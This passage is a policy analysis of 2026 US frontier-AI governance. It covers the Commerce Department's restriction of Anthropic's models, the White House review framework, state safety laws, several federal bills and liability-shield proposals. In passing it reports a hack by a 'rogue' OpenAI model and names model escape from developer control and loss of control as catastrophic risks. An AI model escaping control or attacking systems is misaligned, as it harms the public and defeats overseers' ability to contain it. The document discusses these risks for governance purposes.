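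The limited preview lasted 13 days, while Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. Anthropic's disadvantage was greater than the six-day difference, because it had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it is less clear whether it felt free to do so. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before Lutnick's letter, OpenAI had good reason to expect a refusal would bring an order. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

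### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the review framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The tests and thresholds are classified, but Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not. The White House kept it private anyway. There is a plausible reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the application procedure or the reviewers' identities.

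The next day, officials described the framework to invited companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, August 4) that the framework covers closed models, whose parameters stay private, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The people briefed had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

Open-weight models are exempt, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The exemption is odd from a security standpoint because nobody can withdraw parameters once they are published, so review before release would matter most for these models.

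Suppose that Tarn, the developer in the earlier examples, had not attended the August meeting and finished a closed frontier model that autumn. Tarn could not learn from any public document whether the framework covered its model, which office to approach or what would satisfy the reviewers. Semafor reported industry concern that companies in this position would stay out because they knew too little about the scheme. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* of September 9 reported that people following the process still had those questions. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, wrote about it in Lawfare (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

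### Testing the term "de facto licensing"

The table sets the two interventions and the framework against the six elements of a license.

| Element | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported jailbreak and a finding of military-intelligence risk | "Mythos-like" ability, in the words of Axios' source | Classified cyber threshold; closed, state-of-the-art models |
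| Object | Foreign access to two named models | Public release of one model family | Release of covered models |
| Conditions | None known beforehand; negotiated afterward | No public criteria for wider release | Unpublished |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | White House offices, with the Commerce Department involved | NSA director decides coverage; reviewers not public |
| Appeal | No known route except the courts, where a customer has sued | No formal decision to challenge | Order creates no enforceable rights |
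| Penalty | Export-law penalties; return of the restriction | None in law | None in law |

"De facto" is too weak a term for Anthropic's case, because the letter made it unlawful to give a foreigner access without a license. But this was an export license requirement that applied to one company, whereas a licensing law for AI would apply to every developer that met its criteria.

OpenAI's case is closer to the usual meaning of the phrase. The government decided who could use the model and when to allow its public release, though no statute backed its request. No penalty for refusing was set, but it was reasonable to guess that one would follow.

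The framework has a trigger and an official who decides which models meet it, but the June order gives nobody the power to refuse a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reads the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps together do. This argument is persuasive for June and July, when the threat of an export restriction was recent and officials were clearing individual models. It is less certain for the period since, because both interventions came before the framework existed. The combined system also depends on the government being willing to use export law again and on the courts allowing it.

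No column includes published conditions or a route of appeal. Without published conditions, a developer cannot know what to build or test to win approval. If officials stop it, it has no route of appeal and little choice but to negotiate with them, and they can ask for more than the original problem required.

### Security, secrecy and favoritism

The administration justifies its actions by pointing to what the models can do. In its letter to Anthropic, it cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might exploit them, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The source who spoke to Axios about GPT-5.6 said officials stepped in because of the model's ability and wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards. A White House spokeswoman quoted by IAPP called the June order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation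 and security.

The companies' own statements support much of this. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. OpenAI was more guarded about GPT-5.6. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Mayer Brown had doubts about the law, but thought the reported abilities provided a factual basis for the finding of a military-intelligence risk.

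Early control was arguably justified despite its procedural faults. Anthropic released a public version of Mythos less than three months after deciding that the model was too dangerous for general use, and Congress could hardly have written a licensing law in that time. Officials who hear of a jailbreak also cannot know immediately how much it lets users do. They can lift a temporary restriction later, but they cannot undo a successful attack on a power grid or a bank. Even Conner, who condemns the resulting system, concedes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

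Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had proposed regulating companies instead of models, also accepts the security concern. But in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball objects that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Ball wrote the essay in late June, shortly before joining OpenAI, whose model was then under restriction. Ball predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard, but they cleared Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, before the framework was complete. The prediction was wrong, but the fact that officials approved models without a known standard supports Ball's complaint about discretion.

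Ball also describes harms that a short delay can cause. Developers recover a large part of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each lost week is expensive. They need to see how large numbers of people use a model to make its safeguards more precise. And if only a few approved organizations may use the best models, those that already hold economic and political power gain more of it.

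Conner mainly worries about favoritism. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Conner thinks that history makes a secret process hard to trust. Officials could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or give only one political party early access before an election as a "trusted partner."

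Conner presents these as possibilities. The restriction on GPT-5.6 is some evidence that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic, since they also delayed its main competitor. But they stopped one company by order and the other by request, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the difference reflected the models, the timing or the companies' relations with the White House.

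Some on the right also objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, complained in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

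The case for acting first and explaining later was strongest in June, when officials faced a new danger and had no procedure. It was much weaker by August, when they had a written procedure and chose not to publish it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Conner similarly asks Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

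## Which proposals of 2026 would let government block a model?

By December 2026, legislators and companies had proposed several statutes to replace this improvised control. Most would make developers publish their safety plans and accept audits. They differ on whether a government official could block a model, and on what the official would have to show first. Three state laws give no official that power. At the other extreme, a Senate bill introduced in December would create a full license, with approval required before release. None of the federal proposals has passed.

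### State laws require publication but no permission

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are enacted laws written for frontier developers. All three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer tests for severe dangers and what it does when it finds them. According to the New York State Senate's bill text, the RAISE Act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services carries out the law.

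The duty to comply gives these laws most of their force. A developer chooses what to promise in its framework, but must then keep the promise. If the framework rules out releasing a model that can help build a biological weapon, releasing such a model would break the law. A competitor with a vaguer framework could lawfully release the same model. A state can therefore enforce only the limits on release that a company has set for itself.

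The laws' effect also depends heavily on how strictly officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the states' approach national and added outside audits. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks and risk reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would also have had to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private auditor. CAISI would have licensed these auditors, with a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by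 Section* from Trahan's office. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with the federal government so that it would not be "a single point of failure", according to the office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws.

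Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A blog post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

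| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
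| Very large | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. A verification organization judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which fills the main gap in the state laws. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Because there is no reliable way to measure such risks, two competent organizations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

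The bill requires large developers to register and verification organizations to get a license, but it does not license developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete one. The Commerce Department must revoke a verification organization's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

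A verification organization cannot itself stop a release. After each report, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the organization then has a week to judge whether that plan is adequate. A developer that refuses to hire an organization, give it access or respond to it can face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill lists no penalty for leaving a model's risk above the acceptable level, although the department's regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

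#### The emergency power

Only the Commerce Secretary could stop a model. The Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts only harm caused in certain ways, which include the model escaping its developer's control and giving help with a biological weapon when that help is not publicly available.

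The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
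3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions in it or the danger has passed.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have prevented the June shutdown, because Lutnick relied partly on a different risk, that foreign military intelligence services would get the models.

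The power is still considerable, because a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days, long enough for competitors to catch up. But the Secretary might be unable to act on a grave danger that would take a year or two to develop, because it would not be imminent.

Officials can raise the compute threshold by regulation but cannot lower it, so only Congress could respond as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold.

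### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The two leading American developers published their own plans in June, eight days apart. OpenAI's blueprint, dated June 2, would have CAISI evaluate frontier models before release. The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, according to Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

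A developer would still have reasons to take a bad result seriously. It would have to explain publicly how it was managing the remaining risks, and it could be liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. Khan doubts that these pressures would work yet. The blueprint does not define "severe risk" and states liability only as a principle. There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Khan also points out that the review would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up with every release.

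Anthropic's framework would give government the final decision. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so Tarn's first model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be covered if Tarn also met the revenue or spending requirement. That requirement would keep small companies exempt as training above 10^25 FLOP becomes common.

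The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the plan in an accompanying essay. Frontier models, wrote Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, should go through technical testing as aircraft do under the FAA. A qualified outside body would test each model for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse

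If the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, government could block the release, or reverse it if the model was already out. Amodei wants the power limited to these four areas, with protection against political favoritism. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that government authorizes and inspects.

Several smaller provisions guard against weak testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic's summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presents the risk reports and independent evaluators as additions to what California and New York already require.

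The framework is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in that officials could block a model without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. But "unacceptable" is as hard to define as "acceptable", and the shortage of reliable tests that Khan found in OpenAI's plan would also affect this one. Blocking a model on weak evidence would harm its developer, but the government might act too late if it waited for strong evidence.

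Amodei changed his position as the evidence changed. According to the essay, Anthropic thought in 2023 and 2024 that binding rules would probably miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency laws, including all three state laws. Mythos convinced Amodei that the dangers had become specific enough to regulate. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own models two days after the framework appeared, though under a law with none of the limits the framework recommends.

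#### How each plan would serve its author

OpenAI sells access to its models, and a review that cannot delay a launch protects its release schedule. Khan adds that the blueprint's idea of safety leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which most existing AI rules address and which are a continuing expense for a company with consumer products. The evaluations and audits would also add costs for any startup trying to build frontier models.

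Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A market leader has less to fear from rules that slow everyone down, and a rich company can pay for tests more easily than a smaller competitor. Anthropic also planned to put substantial money behind its legislative proposal. But because Anthropic has some of the most capable models, it would be among the first companies government might block, a risk that OpenAI's weaker plan doesn't create for OpenAI. Commercial interest is a reason to check each plan's details closely, but it can't show which plan is better for the public.

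### Amodei's proposed speed limit

By September, Amodei thought that testing finished models was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, and that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together.

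A second essay at the end of November turned these ideas into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles:

1. requirements to assess a model's risks
2. testing and auditing
3. evaluators embedded in the company
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. pacing the frontier of AI as a whole

The first two develop the June framework, but the speed limit is new. It would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, even if the developer never sold the new model. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*.

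A fixed wait has a practical advantage over approval because no official has to judge whether the model is safe. But it would be harder to enforce, since inspectors would need to see how a company's own researchers use the model, which is presumably one reason for embedding evaluators. A wait also achieves little unless someone tests the model during that time and can extend the wait if the results are bad.

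Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait for itself, less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. The gap is understandable, because a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors, but it also suggests that a developer will do much less voluntarily than it says everyone should do. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

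### Stronger powers in Congress

Support in Congress for stopping models grew in the second half of 2026. In July, after a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, House members announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order this only in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order would do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

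In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let government intervene earlier, by blocking the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

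The negotiators had not settled how strong the blocking power should be or who should run the tests. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and no text had appeared.

In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A liability law does not let government block a model's release, though the risk of damages might persuade a developer to delay it.

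In November, House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy went further by outlining the SAFE AI Act, which would include fines and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They published a full draft on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to news releases carried by Targeted News Service.

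The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Independent verification organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

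Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, mainly because it also addresses AI research done by AI systems. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. But apart from the emergency power, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

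Trahan has published a revised FRONTIER Act. It still lets government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Like the other two bills, and unlike the July version, it leaves stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify stopping it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Nobody in advance | Not applicable; the state can act if the developer breaks the law | Enacted |
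| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | Not applicable | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; Trahan has published a revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | Announced in July |
| Senate draft | Federal government | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Stalled in September; no text |
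| Anthropic's framework | Federal government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Company proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Lack of approval is enough | Announced December 3 |

### A failed test one week before launch

Suppose Tarn has finished its larger model, trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and is big enough to be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A week before launch, its testers find that the model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus by giving help that is not publicly available. The model's safeguards do not reliably prevent this.

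Under the **state laws**, Tarn doesn't need an official's approval to launch, but it is bound by its own framework. If it has promised not to release a model with this ability until the safeguards work, it must wait or risk a penalty. If it has promised only to "consider" the result, it can probably launch on time.

Under **OpenAI's blueprint**, CAISI should already be evaluating the model and may well find the same problem. Tarn must add suitable safeguards and explain why the remaining risk is under control, but CAISI cannot stop the launch even if it finds the explanation weak. If CAISI hasn't finished by the deadline, Tarn can launch without a result, though it may have to pay for any harm that follows.

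Under the **FRONTIER Act** as introduced in July, the decision depends on whether the danger is imminent. If Tarn's verification organization thinks so, it has up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who might then have four days to act. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, perhaps one that allowed a launch without the biology functions. Tarn could argue that a test result does not show that anyone is about to build a weapon. If the Secretary accepted that argument or did nothing, Tarn could launch, but it would have to include the test results in its public report, with any redactions the bill allows.

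Under **Anthropic's framework**, officials would not have to argue about imminence. Biological weapons are one of its four risk areas, so government could block the launch if the outside assessment showed an unacceptable risk. But a week is short for that assessment, and the outcome might depend on whether Tarn had to wait for it.

Under the MONITOR Act, Tarn could not launch without approval, so a slow review would delay Tarn instead of exposing the public to the model. A license is most useful when the danger is serious and the evidence arrives late, as in this case. But if the regulator was understaffed, Tarn would face the same delay with a harmless model.

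### The bills in the next Congress

Any federal bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats then take control of Congress, which will put Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer and Schiff in the majority. Thune and Cruz will lose the positions from which they led the Senate talks.

A Democratic majority makes a blocking power more likely but does not guarantee it. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the sponsors need either his agreement or many Republican votes. So far the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act have none. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, whose support did much to make the July bill credible as a bipartisan measure.

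The White House is also acting without Congress. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. If the developers comply, the new Congress will decide whether to write an existing arrangement into law, and whether a bad audit should be enough to block a model.

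## What could government offer developers that comply?

The federal bills of 2026 rely mainly on fines and orders to make developers comply. But government also controls things that developers want, such as protection against lawsuits and permission to export. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed offering most of these in exchange for safety work. Few of these proposals had become law by December 2026, and California enacted one only after removing its main reward.

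### Protection from lawsuits

Someone harmed with the help of an AI model can try to sue its developer for negligence. That person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Judges and juries decide case by case how much care is enough, so a developer cannot know in advance what it might owe.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary certificate that would remove much of this uncertainty:

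1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses a body, meets its standards and accepts an audit every year.
4. While the developer holds the certificate, nobody can sue it in tort (the law of compensation for injuries) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
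5. The body can withdraw the certificate, and the commission can withdraw the body's license.

Suppose a criminal uses Tarn's certified model to write software that shuts down a group of hospitals. The hospitals could sue the criminal but not Tarn. If the model instead escaped from Tarn's test computers and defrauded people, Tarn would be liable as usual, because no customer had misused it. Tarn would also lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Civil rights, consumer protection and similar laws would still apply.

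Ball wants several private bodies to compete, so that they look for cheaper and better ways to check developers. The bodies might also compete by lowering their standards. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's license, every developer that body certified should lose its protection from lawsuits. Tarn would then have reason to avoid a lenient body, since another client's disaster could leave Tarn open to lawsuits. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. The commission might hesitate to use it, because punishing one careless certifier would also hurt careful developers.

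The argument for the liability shield is that AI resembles the telephone network or the electricity supply. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes its customers commit with electricity. People can use intelligence for almost anything, so a court could treat almost any harm as foreseeable to the company that sells it. Ball also doubts that lawsuits compensate people efficiently. Victims receive roughly half the money paid out in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

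Neither comparison fits well. An AI developer can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones, whereas a phone company does not listen to its customers' calls. Ball even lists such monitoring among the safeguards a good system should encourage. The vaccine program pays injured people from a fund, which Ball's scheme lacks. The hospitals would bear their own losses unless the criminal could pay, so the cost of Tarn's reward would fall on the people its model helped to harm.

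### Immunity, presumptions and caps

Ball prefers full immunity from lawsuits about misuse, which ends a case even if the developer was careless. Under a rebuttable presumption, which is weaker, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the injured party produces evidence that it did not. A cap leaves the developer liable but limits what it pays. Congress chose such a cap for nuclear accidents.

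Suppose the hospitals can prove that the attack succeeded because Tarn carelessly left out a safeguard, though it was not grossly negligent. The table shows what Tarn would pay.

| Rule | Loss of $400 million | Loss of $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $400 million | $800 million |
| Immunity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rebuttable presumption | $400 million | $800 million |
| Cap of $500 million | $400 million | $500 million |
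| Immunity only for losses below $500 million | Nothing | $800 million |

The presumption doesn't help Tarn here because the hospitals have good evidence. Its benefit is modest in general, since a person who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway. Ball expects some developers would decline to join if they received only a presumption.

The last row shows a variant that Ball suggests, which works in the opposite way to a cap. Tarn would escape smaller claims but remain fully exposed to the largest ones, which are the main reason for regulating frontier models. But someone would have to estimate the damage before the lawsuit that would normally establish it, and Ball would have the statute name a neutral party to do so. Ball also considers replacing immunity with a presumption above the threshold, which would make the jump from paying nothing to paying everything less abrupt.

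### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of this plan. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and a certificate would defeat any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there.

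This went well beyond Ball's proposal, because it covered harm that involved no misuse and protected companies that merely used a certified product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified driving software in its cars despite noticing serious faults. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not sue the company or the developer.

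The bill's offer of immunity was apparently not enough to make industry groups accept an unfamiliar regulator. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet, whose members stood to gain from the immunity. The Chamber objected that terms such as "heightened care" had no clear meaning, and both groups worried that the bill shut industry out of the certifying bodies.

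In April 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version in May. By July 2026 the presumption was gone too. The long summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), written for a hearing that month, lists no protection from lawsuits.

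Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for choosing independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one. An organization may charge the developer it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

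That gives Tarn very little. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good safety standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and flexible in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer would join mainly to reassure customers and would pay for its own audit, and injured people would keep their right to sue.

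### Immunity in return for disclosure

The federal RISE Act, which is unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, asks developers for information instead of a certificate. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune from suits over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return it would have to:

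- publish a description of the model's training data, test results, intended uses and limits
- publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety
- tell professionals about known weaknesses and suitable uses
- update all of this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault

The immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct. A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose its protection only for later harm that the missing update caused.

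If a doctor relied on Tarn's model and prescribed a dangerous dose, the patient could sue the doctor but not Tarn. Lummis denied that this amounted to blanket immunity. The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) explains that professionals would have to check what the system tells them and stand behind their advice. That is reasonable if the doctor can easily spot a mistake, but less so when the model has drawn on thousands of records that the doctor has no time to read. The bill also sets no minimum standard of reliability, so a developer could publish poor test results and still qualify for protection. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* still listed the bill in committee in June 2026.

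An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applied the same idea to catastrophes. A frontier developer would not be liable for certain disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. It would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and report its test results when it released a model. Intentional or reckless conduct would remove the protection. The immunity would apply only to the largest harms, the reverse of Ball's $500 million variant.

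OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic supported a rival bill that required public safety plans. Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was too weak to pass in Illinois. The state instead enacted SB 315, which both companies supported. That law makes large developers pay for an annual outside audit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

A company that does not expect to lose in court has little reason to work for a liability shield. *Policy in Action*, by the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for safer technology, therefore starts by increasing liability. It proposes that the law treat AI as a product, so that developers answer for unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Developers that met risk-management standards would then receive limited protection. Clearer liability would also make a certificate more attractive.

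### Relief from state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would save developers from following several sets of rules. It would cost the federal budget almost nothing, but states would lose the power to protect their residents in their own way.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have displaced state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. According to Roll Call, these included the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that requires summaries of training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says that states could still have regulated how people use AI, and that injured people could still have sued under the common law. Developers' relief from the state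 laws would have ended after three years.

In exchange, large developers would have published safety frameworks and paid for audits twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that these duties would also have expired after three years. Congress would then have had to renew both halves of the bargain or let both lapse, giving both developers and safety groups a reason to negotiate.

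But developers would have received this relief whether or not they complied. Tarn could have ignored the federal rules, paid its fines and remained exempt from California's law. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have had the same exemption without having to hire an auditor. Preemption on these terms may win the industry's support for a statute, but it gives companies no extra reason to obey it. Congress could fix this by exempting only developers that hold a current certificate. SB 3444 had a small provision of this type that would count compliance with another state's similar law as compliance in Illinois.

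The draft offered legal immunity to auditors instead of developers. Nobody could have sued a verification organization over losses from a model it had audited. Because one catastrophe could bankrupt a small firm, this immunity might have helped create a new profession quickly, but it would also have removed a reason for auditors to be careful.

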